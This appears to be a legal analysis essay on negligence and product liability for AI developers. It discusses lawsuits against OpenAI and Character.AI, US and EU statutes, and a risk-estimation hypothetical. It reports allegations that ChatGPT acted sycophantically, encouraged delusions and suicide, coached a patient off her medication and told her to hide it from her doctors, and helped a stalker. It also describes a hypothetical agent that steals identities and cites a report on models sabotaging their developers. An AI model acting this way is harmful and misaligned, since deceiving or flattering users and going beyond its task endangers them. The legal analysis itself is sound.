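- at least 100 deaths, or serious injury or illness to at least 500 people
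- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months

Deaths and injuries count if they come from a single event or add up over twelve months. A developer could not defend itself by saying that its model had acted unexpectedly. But if it had released the model's weights, the numbers others need to run and modify the model, the bill refers to liability for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm within five years. This may be meant as a concession to developers that can no longer control how people use their models, but it isn't clear that it would work, because another part of the same section makes developers liable for all catastrophic harm without mentioning an exception.

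The bill would help only after a catastrophe, when the developer might already be bankrupt, and it doesn't require insurance or provide damages for near-misses. It would therefore do little about the problem that led Weil to propose punitive damages.

The Future of Life Institute has also drafted a product liability bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, under which a developer can be liable for a defective model whether or not anyone foresaw its specific output. But in deciding whether the model was defective, a court would consider whether the developer had tested for foreseeable uses and protected against foreseeable misuse. The jury would therefore face much the same questions as in a negligence case, though the developer would have to keep testing records for at least six years.

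A product liability rule based only on malfunctions could avoid those questions, but it might penalize developers for trying to make their models safer. In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, Geistfeld (2026) explains that developers typically give safety measures goals such as "filter harmful content." If a court treats every departure from such a goal as a malfunction, the developer is strictly liable whenever the filter fails, however good it is. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax." A developer that built no filter could not be liable for a filter malfunction, though it might be liable for omitting one.

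The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers software, including AI systems, placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, but not that the company was careless. Under the development-risk defense, the company is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product after release, as many AI developers do through updates, the relevant knowledge includes what became available during that period.

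This defense is harder to use than an ordinary argument about foreseeability. In *Commission v. United Kingdom* (1997), the EU's highest court held that the test under the previous directive was the most advanced knowledge anywhere, as long as the company could have had access to it. The company's own knowledge and the norms of its industry didn't matter. The court's adviser thought that access might be a problem if, for example, a researcher in Manchuria had published a discovery only in Chinese in a local journal. An AI developer could hardly claim the same difficulty with a danger that other researchers had described online.

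Member states can remove the defense. Under the previous directive, Finland and Luxembourg removed it for all products, and Spain removed it for food and medicines. Countries that want to keep existing exceptions have to notify the European Commission by December 9, 2026. They can also create new ones, but only for specific kinds of products and only if the exception is proportionate and in the public interest. A country could therefore try to remove the defense for some AI systems without changing the rule for other products.

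An English case shows how the defense might apply to a developer that knew about a danger but could not remove it. In *A v. National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. The authorities knew that some blood carried the infection, but for much of the period they had no test to identify which bags were infected. The judge, applying the previous directive, still held them liable because the defense covered only unknown risks.

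A developer that knows its agent sometimes deceives people but cannot predict when would be in a similar position. However, the patients won partly because the public had not known about the risk and was entitled to expect clean blood. AI companies have repeatedly warned the public about their products, so they could argue that people no longer expect an AI agent to be completely reliable and that an occasional failure doesn't make it defective.

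## What courts and statutes look at now

American courts have only begun to apply negligence law to AI developers. As of December 2026, no court appears to have decided after a trial whether the developer of a chatbot or an AI agent took reasonable care. Most rulings so far have come early in a case, often because the defendant asked the judge to dismiss it. The judge then assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. If the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiff still has to prove her allegations, but the ruling gives some idea of what she will have to show.

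### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that made the app, its two founders and Google, which she accused of helping them. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025), Judge Anne Conway let several of Garcia's claims go ahead in May 2025, including wrongful death, but dismissed a claim for intentionally causing emotional distress.

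The parties disputed both foresight and precautions. Florida courts generally find a duty of care when a defendant's conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk. Garcia alleged that the defendants knew their product was dangerous, and the judge accepted that, if so, they created a foreseeable risk by releasing it. The judge described that risk in general terms, so Garcia did not have to allege that anyone had foreseen what would happen to her son.

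Precautions mattered more to the product liability claims. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes a passage in which the judge treated the app as a product as far as the claims arose from defects in the app itself, rather than from "ideas or expressions" within it. Garcia could therefore complain, for example, that the company had failed to check users' ages, but not simply that a character had voiced a harmful idea. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open after this ruling. The quoted passage suggests that the judge had answered it for Garcia's own case, though one trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts.

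Actual knowledge mattered most in Garcia's claim that Google aided and abetted wrongdoing. Such a claim normally requires that the defendant knew of the wrongdoing, not just that it should have known. Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project report that the judge found she had adequately alleged that Google knew. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and no jury decided what Google knew or whether the app's safeguards were good enough.

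### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

The largest group of suits is in San Francisco, where a state court agreed in February 2026 to coordinate twelve cases against OpenAI as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). Coordination puts similar cases before one judge but doesn't decide who should win. By July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Another four plaintiffs sued in October, and their lawyers expect those cases to join the proceeding too (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

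These plaintiffs mainly attack OpenAI's precautions. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and suicidal thoughts, that its design made it sycophantic (too eager to agree with and please users), and that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequate safety testing. But they usually allege foresight as well. In *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, which McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes, the parents of a 23-year-old who killed himself accuse OpenAI of careless design and allege that it knew, or should have known, about the danger.

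In October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan filed a suit that is unusually specific about the precaution OpenAI allegedly failed to take. Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February. Her parents allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her seizure medication over about 25 days and urged her not to tell her doctors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that OpenAI's published rules for its models include a ban on reproducing copyrighted text that users can't override, while its guidance against giving regulated medical advice has less authority. The parents argue that OpenAI "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed" because it had already built one for copyright.

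This argument resembles the one about radios in *The T.J. Hooper*, except that the parents compare OpenAI with itself rather than with its competitors. It is a good answer to any claim that a firm rule was technically impossible. It is less convincing about the burden of such a rule, because a ban on medication advice would affect far more people than a ban on copying books. OpenAI has said that over 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, and many of them presumably get useful answers. A narrower rule against helping people stop prescribed medicines without a doctor would be easier to defend under the Hand formula. OpenAI called Wan's death heartbreaking and pointed out that it has since withdrawn the model she used.

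Some families suing over ChatGPT have tried to avoid the argument about reasonable care. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the plaintiffs' motion to coordinate eight of the cases. In four of those eight, the plaintiffs rely on negligence per se. Under this doctrine, a defendant who breaks a law meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred can be negligent for that reason alone, and California courts presume negligence in such cases. The jury then doesn't have to decide from scratch which precautions were worth their cost.

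The law these plaintiffs cite makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide, so a court would have to decide who acted deliberately. If ChatGPT doesn't have intentions the way a person does, the families may have to show that people at OpenAI meant to encourage suicide, which is much harder than showing that they were careless. A claim meant to avoid the question of reasonable care could then end up depending on the company's state of mind.

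In *Raine v. OpenAI*, OpenAI has defended itself on both precautions and foreseeability. It cited as a precaution that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The parties also dispute whether the company tested its model properly before release. OpenAI also blamed Raine's "unauthorized" and "unforeseeable" use of ChatGPT, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

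The second argument is that the user, rather than the model, was unpredictable. That seems hard to claim about a troubled teenager who confides in a chatbot. There is also some tension in calling a use both forbidden and unpredictable, because a company that forbids a particular use has usually thought about it.

### Two deaths and two risks

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. He had spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT, whose replies allegedly affirmed his beliefs that his family was spying on him and that his mother was trying to kill him. Her estate's suit against OpenAI is now among the coordinated cases in state court in San Francisco. His estate sued OpenAI in federal court, where the company asked the judge to dismiss or pause the case because the state court was already dealing with much the same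 dispute.

Judge Richard Seeborg denied the motion to dismiss on April 13, 2026. The estate's law firm, Hagens Berman, correctly lists the denial on its website, but the listing is easy to misread because the judge decided only that both cases could proceed at once. He did not decide whether OpenAI had been careless, or even whether the estate had properly alleged that it was.

He wrote that a claim for failure to warn depends on the defendant's knowledge of the risk, "actual or constructive" (quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). He thought the risk that Soelberg would harm himself might not be the same as the risk that he would harm his mother, so the state case might not settle the federal one.

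The generality problem arises again here, where a single series of conversations led to two deaths. Suppose OpenAI's records showed that it knew ChatGPT could encourage suicidal users but had never considered that it might encourage violence against their relatives. Soelberg's estate could rely on what OpenAI actually knew, but his mother's estate would have to prove that a reasonable developer would have thought of violence too. It would be odd if her claim were weaker, since she was not even using ChatGPT.

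The difference matters less if the estates argue about design, because training the model to question paranoid beliefs, or to stop discussing them, would have protected both mother and son. Soelberg's estate argues from both foreseen risk and inadequate precautions. It alleges that OpenAI knew about the danger to mentally ill users and that the company "rushed through or ignored" its own safety procedures before releasing the model.

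### What a company knows about one user

Several other plaintiffs say that OpenAI should have known that a particular user was dangerous. A developer can be nearly certain that some of its users are dangerous without knowing which ones, and the cases differ mainly in how OpenAI could have identified the user.

In *Doe v. OpenAI*, the plaintiff says she told the company herself. She sued in April 2026 under a pseudonym, alleging that ChatGPT had fed her ex-boyfriend's delusions and helped him harass her. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* quotes her complaint at length. She alleges the following:

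- In August 2025 an automated system flagged the man for activity related to mass-casualty weapons, and OpenAI deactivated his account.
- The next day, an employee reviewed the account, decided that this was a mistake and restored it. The account contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and named people he was stalking.
- In November she reported him to OpenAI by name. The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and promised appropriate action, but did nothing.
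- In January 2026 police arrested him, and prosecutors charged him with communicating bomb threats and with assault.

Doe's main claim is negligent entrustment, which covers giving a dangerous thing to someone likely to misuse it, such as lending a car to a drunk friend. The lender must know, or have reason to know, that the friend is drunk. Doe alleges that OpenAI "knew or should have known" about her ex-boyfriend, which is the ordinary negligence formula.

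If her allegations are true, the Hand formula is easy to apply. OpenAI would have had specific warnings about this user, so it would not have been relying on an estimate of the danger from an average one. The precaution would also have been a small burden, since OpenAI had already closed his account and only had to leave it closed. The dispute is about both foresight and precautions, but the warnings matter most because they make the omitted precaution look unreasonable.

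OpenAI says it first heard of "the situation" on April 8 and blocked the man's access that day, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. That is hard to reconcile with Doe's account of her November report, unless "the situation" meant only his upcoming release from a mental health facility. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked for the time being and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs. The order protected her while the case continued but did not decide whether OpenAI had been negligent.

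In February 2026 an eighteen-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI's systems had flagged her account eight months earlier over conversations about gun violence. The company closed the account but did not tell the police, and she opened another. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that survivors accuse OpenAI's public relations officials of overruling safety staff who wanted to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. Nobody seems to dispute that the company had some warning, so the argument is over how serious the danger looked at the time and what OpenAI should have done.

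These suits may lead a court to decide whether an AI company has a duty like a therapist's. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect an intended victim once they know, or by the standards of their profession should know, that a patient is seriously dangerous. In November 2026 OpenAI argued that this standard should not apply to it, according to *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026).

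OpenAI has a point, because a therapist knows her patients and is trained to judge how dangerous they are, while someone reviewing flagged chats may have only a transcript, which could be from a novelist. But this difference seems a better argument for being careful about when to call the police than for having no duty at all. It would also be a weak defense if OpenAI's own investigators had judged the threat credible, as the plaintiffs allege.

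The Florida State University suits go further, because the plaintiffs rely heavily on what ChatGPT itself could have recognized. A gunman killed two people on the campus in April 2025. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was one of the victims, has sued OpenAI and the accused shooter. According to News From The States, she alleges that the accused man's conversations with ChatGPT would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that he was planning to hurt people. She argues that either ChatGPT failed to make the connection or OpenAI never properly designed it to do so.

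OpenAI's reply is mainly about foresight. In a related suit by another woman, it argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no legal duty to give any warning that might have stopped him (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It has also argued that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended several of the suits, and *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on November 25, 2026, that OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss those too.

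The strength of OpenAI's argument depends on what the plaintiffs say it should have done. If they say it should have called the police, it matters a great deal whether OpenAI knew anything about this man. When an employee learns something at work, courts usually treat the employer as knowing it too, but it is far from clear that they would do the same for a conversation that only a model had processed. The plaintiffs would probably have to argue that OpenAI had constructive knowledge, because a reasonable developer would have had a system that flagged his conversations for a person to read. The dispute about foresight would then become a dispute about monitoring, which is a precaution.

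If the plaintiffs say instead that OpenAI should have trained ChatGPT to stop helping people who seem to be planning violence, it hardly matters that nobody knew this man's plans. OpenAI only had to foresee that some user would plan an attack, which is easy to foresee with hundreds of millions of users. Its better defense is causation. If ChatGPT gave him only facts he could have found with a search engine, refusing to answer might not have prevented the shooting. The plaintiffs can respond with their allegation that ChatGPT also encouraged him.

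### Suits by state governments

States have also begun to sue. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* lists negligence and gross negligence among the claims. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to take precautions, such as checking the age of free users. By late summer the two sides were still arguing over whether the case belonged in state or federal court.

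Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix describe the states' main accusation as deception, in that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not. A state can argue this without proving that any particular safeguard was worth its cost, because the claim depends on whether what the company told people matched what its products did. The states also cite warnings from whistleblowers as evidence that OpenAI should have known about the dangers. Iowa added a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and the suits refer to the break-in at Hugging Face.

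### The statutes

Legislatures have focused more on what developers must disclose than on when they are liable for damages. The table lists the main American laws and bills that bear on reasonable care, except strict liability bills.

| Law or bill | Status | Could an injured person sue under it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | No, the attorney general would have enforced it |
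| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No, the attorney general enforces it |
| California AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | It creates no new claim but limits defenses to existing ones |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, with duties starting in January 2027 | No, the attorney general enforces it |
| Federal AI LEAD Act | Introduced in September 2025 and still only a proposal | Yes |

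SB 1047, which was never enacted, came closest to writing a duty of reasonable care for AI developers into state law. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," which included mass casualties and cyberattacks on infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage. To decide whether a developer had done so, a court would have considered how good its safety plan was, how faithfully it followed the plan, how the plan compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks.

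Most of these considerations are about precautions, and the comparison with other developers resembles the use of industry custom in *The T.J. Hooper*. The last one partly concerns foresight, but it depends on how thoroughly the developer looked for risks rather than on what it believed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He did not object to safety rules for developers in general.

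SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The law imposes no general duty of reasonable care, but the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of its requirements.

In SB 53's findings, the legislature said that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks." This is close to the Hand formula but leaves out the burden of precautions. Nobody can enforce a finding, though a court might cite it when deciding what reasonable care means. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Most current lawsuits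 concern much smaller harms, which SB 53 doesn't directly address.

Its frameworks may be more useful to plaintiffs than its findings. A framework is a public record of the dangers a company had in mind and the precautions it promised to take. If the company's model later helped someone attack a hospital, the patients could point to any promises it had not kept. The company could also use the framework to show it had thought carefully about the danger.

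The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a criminal used a model to cause harm, that harm would have counted against the developer only if the developer's own conduct was a substantial factor, the criminal's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through design, security or safety measures. This test therefore required both foreseeability and an available precaution. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and replaced much of the act with rules modeled on SB 53.

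AB 316 is the California law most likely to matter in an ordinary injury case. It bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a defense, that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still raise any other defense, present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was partly at fault.

For example, suppose someone sues the developer of the agent that stole people's identities after its user asked it to start a business. The developer can't escape liability by arguing that the agent, rather than the company, committed the theft, but it can still argue that no reasonable developer would have expected the agent to steal. These arguments might sound similar, because the developer's evidence that the theft was unforeseeable could be that the agent came up with the idea by itself. A judge would probably have to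 admit that evidence on foreseeability while telling the jury that the agent's independence is not an excuse.

AB 316 therefore leaves the arguments about foresight almost unchanged, though it stops a developer from treating its system as a separate wrongdoer. Courts may also have to decide whether the law applies to events before 2026, which include many of the deaths in the ChatGPT cases.

The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would go much further by making AI systems products under federal law. Injured people could sue developers for careless design, failure to warn, breach of an express promise or an unreasonably dangerous defect. In a design case, the plaintiff would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. This test combines foresight with precaution, since the alternative design is the precaution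 the developer failed to take. The Wan family could satisfy it by proposing a firm rule about medication and showing that OpenAI could have foreseen the danger. States could still provide stronger protections.

### Whether federal law will override the states

The federal government might preempt some of these rules, which would prevent states from applying them. Faegre Drinker's *Potential Challenges to State AI Laws; Senate Hearing on AI* (2025) described a draft executive order that would have the Justice Department challenge state AI laws. The White House had reportedly put the draft on hold, but President Trump signed a version in December 2025. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the department still has to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution.

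Its first major target was Colorado. By May 2026 both the department and Elon Musk's xAI were challenging the state's AI law in court, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026). The law as originally passed in 2024 required developers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination. This duty is worded much like negligence, but a ruling against Colorado would not necessarily affect ordinary negligence claims, because negligence law applies to everyone, not just AI developers.

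Congress could override those claims too. It has done this for some medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally can't use state tort law to challenge the design of a device that federal regulators had approved through their strictest process. Nobody approves AI models in a comparable way, so a similar rule would leave injured people with neither a lawsuit nor a regulator's review. The dispute over preemption has not stopped states from suing OpenAI under their own laws.

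### Defenses that could end a case early

A court might never consider precautions or foresight if a developer wins on other grounds. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects websites from liability for what other people post. AI companies may claim the same protection, but a chatbot generates its own answers, and plaintiffs deliberately base their claims on its design. The First Amendment is another possible defense. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway let Character Technologies assert its users' right to receive speech, but declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. Both questions will probably reach appeals courts, according to National Law Review.

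OpenAI also describes ChatGPT as a service. If a court agreed, the product liability claims would fail, but the negligence claims could continue because service providers have to take reasonable care too. Families would then depend even more on showing what OpenAI should have foreseen or done differently.

A recent California verdict against social media companies may be the best guide to how juries will react to claims against AI developers. The jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a child and awarded millions of dollars. In June 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* quotes her finding of substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff, whatever content the plaintiff saw there. Meta expects to win on appeal. The distinction between design and content may also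 be harder to apply to a chatbot, because what it writes is largely a result of how the company designed it.

In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in which the driver was using Autopilot, an AI system that controls the car. The jury was deciding product liability claims about Autopilot's design and warnings, so it did not have to say whether Tesla had been negligent.

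## Developers who foresaw a risk but underestimated it

Most plaintiffs now suing AI developers say that the company ignored a danger or considered it too hastily. But a company can also assess a danger and underestimate how likely it is. Since *Vaughan v. Menlove*, sincerely believing an estimate has not been a defense to negligence. Courts still have to decide how wrong an estimate can be before acting on it is negligent.

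Suppose a developer is about to release a model that criminals could use to spread a computer worm through thousands of hospitals. The attack would injure patients and do $10 billion of harm. A $20 million monitoring system would prevent it. Under the Hand formula, the developer should buy the system if the chance of an attack is above 0.2%, because 0.2% of $10 billion is $20 million. The developer puts the chance at 0.1%, which makes the expected harm only $10 million, so it releases the model without the system. The best estimate, based on what anyone could have found out at the time, was 0.5%, or $50 million of expected harm. The attack happens, and the patients sue.

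### Four ways to get it wrong

The developer's decision could have come about in any of these ways:

- **Reasonable error.** A competent team ran thorough tests, consulted hospital security experts and arrived at 0.1%. Only a kind of test that few people had thought of would have pointed to 0.5%.
- **Carelessness.** One engineer produced the figure in an afternoon by copying it from the file on an older, much weaker model.
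- **Shading.** The team arrived at 0.5%, and managers who wanted to keep the launch date sent the estimate back until it fell below 0.2%.
- **No estimate.** Nobody asked how likely an attack was, so there was never a figure of 0.1% at all.

The team can shade its estimate without anyone lying. Suppose it multiplies five probabilities: that criminals try, that they get past the model's filters, that the model helps them enough, that the worm spreads, and that it injures patients. If managers ask for a slightly more optimistic view of each, and each falls by a little over a quarter, the overall estimate falls from 0.5% to 0.1%.

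The table shows who would be liable under the main positions. It assumes that a reasonable developer would have estimated the risk at about 0.5% in every case except the reasonable error.

| | Precautions, judged by the best estimate | Precautions, judged by a reasonable estimate (present law) | Actual foresight | Strict liability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasonable error | Liable | Not liable | Liable | Liable |
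| Carelessness | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Shading | Liable | Liable, perhaps with punitive damages | Liable | Liable |
| No estimate | Liable | Liable | Not liable | Liable |

Basing liability on actual foresight gives the strangest results. The team that worked hard and made an understandable mistake would be liable because it foresaw the risk, while the company that never thought about hospitals would not. A defender of the rule could revise it so that a developer is liable only if its precautions were inadequate by its own estimate of the risk, which is close to the rule Menlove's lawyers wanted. The careful team would then avoid liability, but so would the engineer who spent an afternoon on the problem.

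Zimmerman, the philosopher who traces all blame to knowing wrongdoing, would probably blame only the managers who lowered the estimate, unless the engineer knew that an afternoon wasn't enough. This view seems a sensible guide to punitive damages. The managers had seen the higher figure and set it aside for reasons unrelated to the evidence, which is close to consciously disregarding a known risk. They could still argue that a 0.5% chance isn't "substantial", though that is hard to argue when the risk is an attack on thousands of hospitals.

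Under strict liability, the patients wouldn't have to argue about the estimate, but the developer would have made the same decision. A developer that honestly believes the chance is 0.1% expects to pay $10 million on average, and won't spend $20 million to avoid that. It would only have a stronger reason to check its estimate. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Filan raised a similar problem, and Weil answered that his insurance requirement would give a more cautious company a say in the decision. Weil also accepted that only a ban would prevent a disaster from a system that looked safe given everything anyone could have known.

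### What a reasonable estimate requires

The attack doesn't prove that the developer's 0.1% estimate was wrong, since one-in-a-thousand events do sometimes happen. A jury therefore has to look at how the developer reached that estimate.

The best guide is probably an asbestos case, the Fifth Circuit's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973). Borel, an insulation worker, had breathed asbestos dust for 33 years and died of the diseases it caused. None of the manufacturers had tested what their products did to the people who installed them. The court held them to the knowledge and skill of an expert. Under that standard, a manufacturer must keep up with the science and test its products rather than wait for others to raise the alarm, and its research must be "commensurate with the dangers involved." Borel won on a strict liability claim for failure to warn, but the court said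 that foreseeability in such a claim matches the standard of care in negligence.

The opinion also describes a misleadingly low estimate. A 1945 survey of insulation workers in Navy shipyards found only three cases of asbestosis and concluded that the work was relatively safe. But 95% of the workers had done the job for less than ten years, and the disease generally takes ten to twenty-five years or more to appear. When researchers examined 1,522 members of an insulation workers' union for a study published in 1965, they found signs of asbestosis in almost half, and in over 90% of those with more than forty years' experience. A manufacturer could have cited the 1945 conclusion in good faith, but if it had read the whole paper, it would have noticed that the survey included hardly any long-serving workers, which the paper itself warned about.

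An AI developer could make the same mistake by concluding that a new model poses little risk after six months without incidents, when criminals need a year to learn how to use it.

How much a developer should investigate depends partly on what it could learn. Suppose it thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.5%, and one more test would reveal which. Without the test, it should buy the monitoring system for $20 million, because the average chance of 0.3% implies $30 million of expected harm. With the test, it would buy the system half the time and accept $10 million of expected harm the other half, for an average cost of $15 million. The test is therefore worth up to $5 million. A developer that skipped both a $1 million test and the monitoring system could hardly call its estimate of the risk reasonable.

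Mukherjee and Chang note that a professional AI developer has to take care in proportion to its superior knowledge. A lack of expertise doesn't lower the standard of care in the same way. Two companies could therefore both estimate the risk at 0.1% and only one be negligent, because only that company had unpublished evidence that its model was unusually good at writing computer worms.

Expertise can occasionally help a developer too. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), another asbestos case, the California Supreme Court said that a manufacturer whose own tests contradicted the rest of the scientific community might reasonably decide that a warning was unnecessary, and so escape liability for negligence. It would still be strictly liable for failing to warn of risks that were known or knowable from the science of the time. Similarly, an AI developer with good tests of its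 own model may be entitled to trust them over an alarming paper about another developer's model.

### Whether trying should count

The patients are just as badly hurt whether a developer underestimated the risk or never tried to estimate it. If careful work would have produced an estimate of 0.5%, both developers left out a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. Treating them alike seems unfair to the one that tried, but giving credit for any attempt would let a company protect itself by writing down a number.

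A developer's attempt to assess a risk should help its defense only as far as the attempt was adequate. A careful assessment can defeat a negligence claim completely, even if it underestimated the risk. A careless but honest assessment should at least help against punitive damages, especially in comparison with a company that avoided the question because it feared the answer. A company that never thought about the risk is harder to rank. It was probably no more reckless than one that assessed the risk carelessly, though a large developer that releases a powerful model without considering cyberattacks may have trouble persuading a jury that this was only an oversight.

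Failing to estimate the risk isn't enough for liability by itself. Suppose a careful estimate would have been 0.1% after all. A reasonable developer would then also have gone without the monitoring system, so the failure to investigate made no difference to the patients. But the patients may never be able to show what a careful estimate would have been, because nobody made one. Ramakrishnan points out that courts often relax the proof of causation in such situations. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi wrote that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain type of accident more likely, and that type of accident happens, a jury can infer that the negligence caused it. This would help the patients if the evidence was unclear, but not if the developer could show that good tests would have indicated a low risk.

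### Whether uncertainty calls for more care

Uncertainty about whether the chance is 0.1% or 0.5% is a poor argument for skipping the monitoring system, even though the developer may well be right that nobody can tell the two apart. If the true chance is 0.5%, skipping the system saves $20 million and causes $50 million of expected harm, for a net loss of $30 million. If the true chance is 0.1%, the system costs only $10 million more than the expected harm it prevents. So the developer should skip the system only if it is at least 75% sure that the chance is 0.1%.

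The argument becomes much stronger as the range of estimates widens. If the rival estimate were 10% instead of 0.5%, the developer would have to be about 99% sure of its own figure.

This can go too far, because a plaintiff can nearly always find someone with an alarming estimate, and here a little more than a 1% chance that the estimate is right would be enough to require the precaution. CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter in an open casebook, says that tort law doesn't aim for a high level of precaution against risks that are merely possible and not likely. That can't be literally right for very large harms, since a 0.5% chance of an attack isn't "likely" either and is still well worth $20 million to prevent. But a developer can reasonably give almost no weight to an estimate that has almost no evidence behind it, however large the estimate is.

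Uncertainty can also count against a precaution. A monitoring system might block hospital staff who use the model to find weaknesses in their own networks, and the developer may be just as unsure how much harm that would do.

Uncertainty is a better reason to delay a release than to abandon it, particularly when the developer will soon know more. Weil told Filan that if a company thought a release carried even a one in a million chance of human extinction, he would want it to wait six months for better tools. In the hospital case, a few months of limited access might show whether 0.1% or 0.5% was more accurate, and the developer would lose only some early revenue.

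### When experts disagree a thousandfold

Experts on AI risk disagree by far more than a factor of five. JLW Newsletter (2026) lists estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe from three computer scientists who shared a Turing Award, the leading prize in their field. Geoffrey Hinton says 10% to 20%, Yoshua Bengio about 20%, and Yann LeCun less than 0.01%. Bengio's figure is at least two thousand times LeCun's.

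People inside the companies give high figures too. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). MyJoyOnline reports that he called the risk from existing models "low" but worried that AI might soon be able to improve itself.

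A court would need a different figure from any of these. Hubinger's estimate covers every company's AI for ten years, including systems that don't exist yet, while the jury in the hospital case has to consider one model, one release date and one kind of harm. There is no sound way to convert the estimate into a figure for that one release. Dividing a 10% chance evenly among two hundred major releases would give each about 0.05%, but Hubinger evidently thinks the risk is concentrated in later models, and extinction is a far greater harm than a $10 billion cyberattack.

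*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer to what a court needs, because it covers a particular kind of danger from particular models at a particular date. It found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the models Anthropic had deployed as of summer 2025 would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. But "very low" could describe either 0.1% or 0.5%, and in the hospital case the developer should buy the monitoring system only if the risk is 0.5%.

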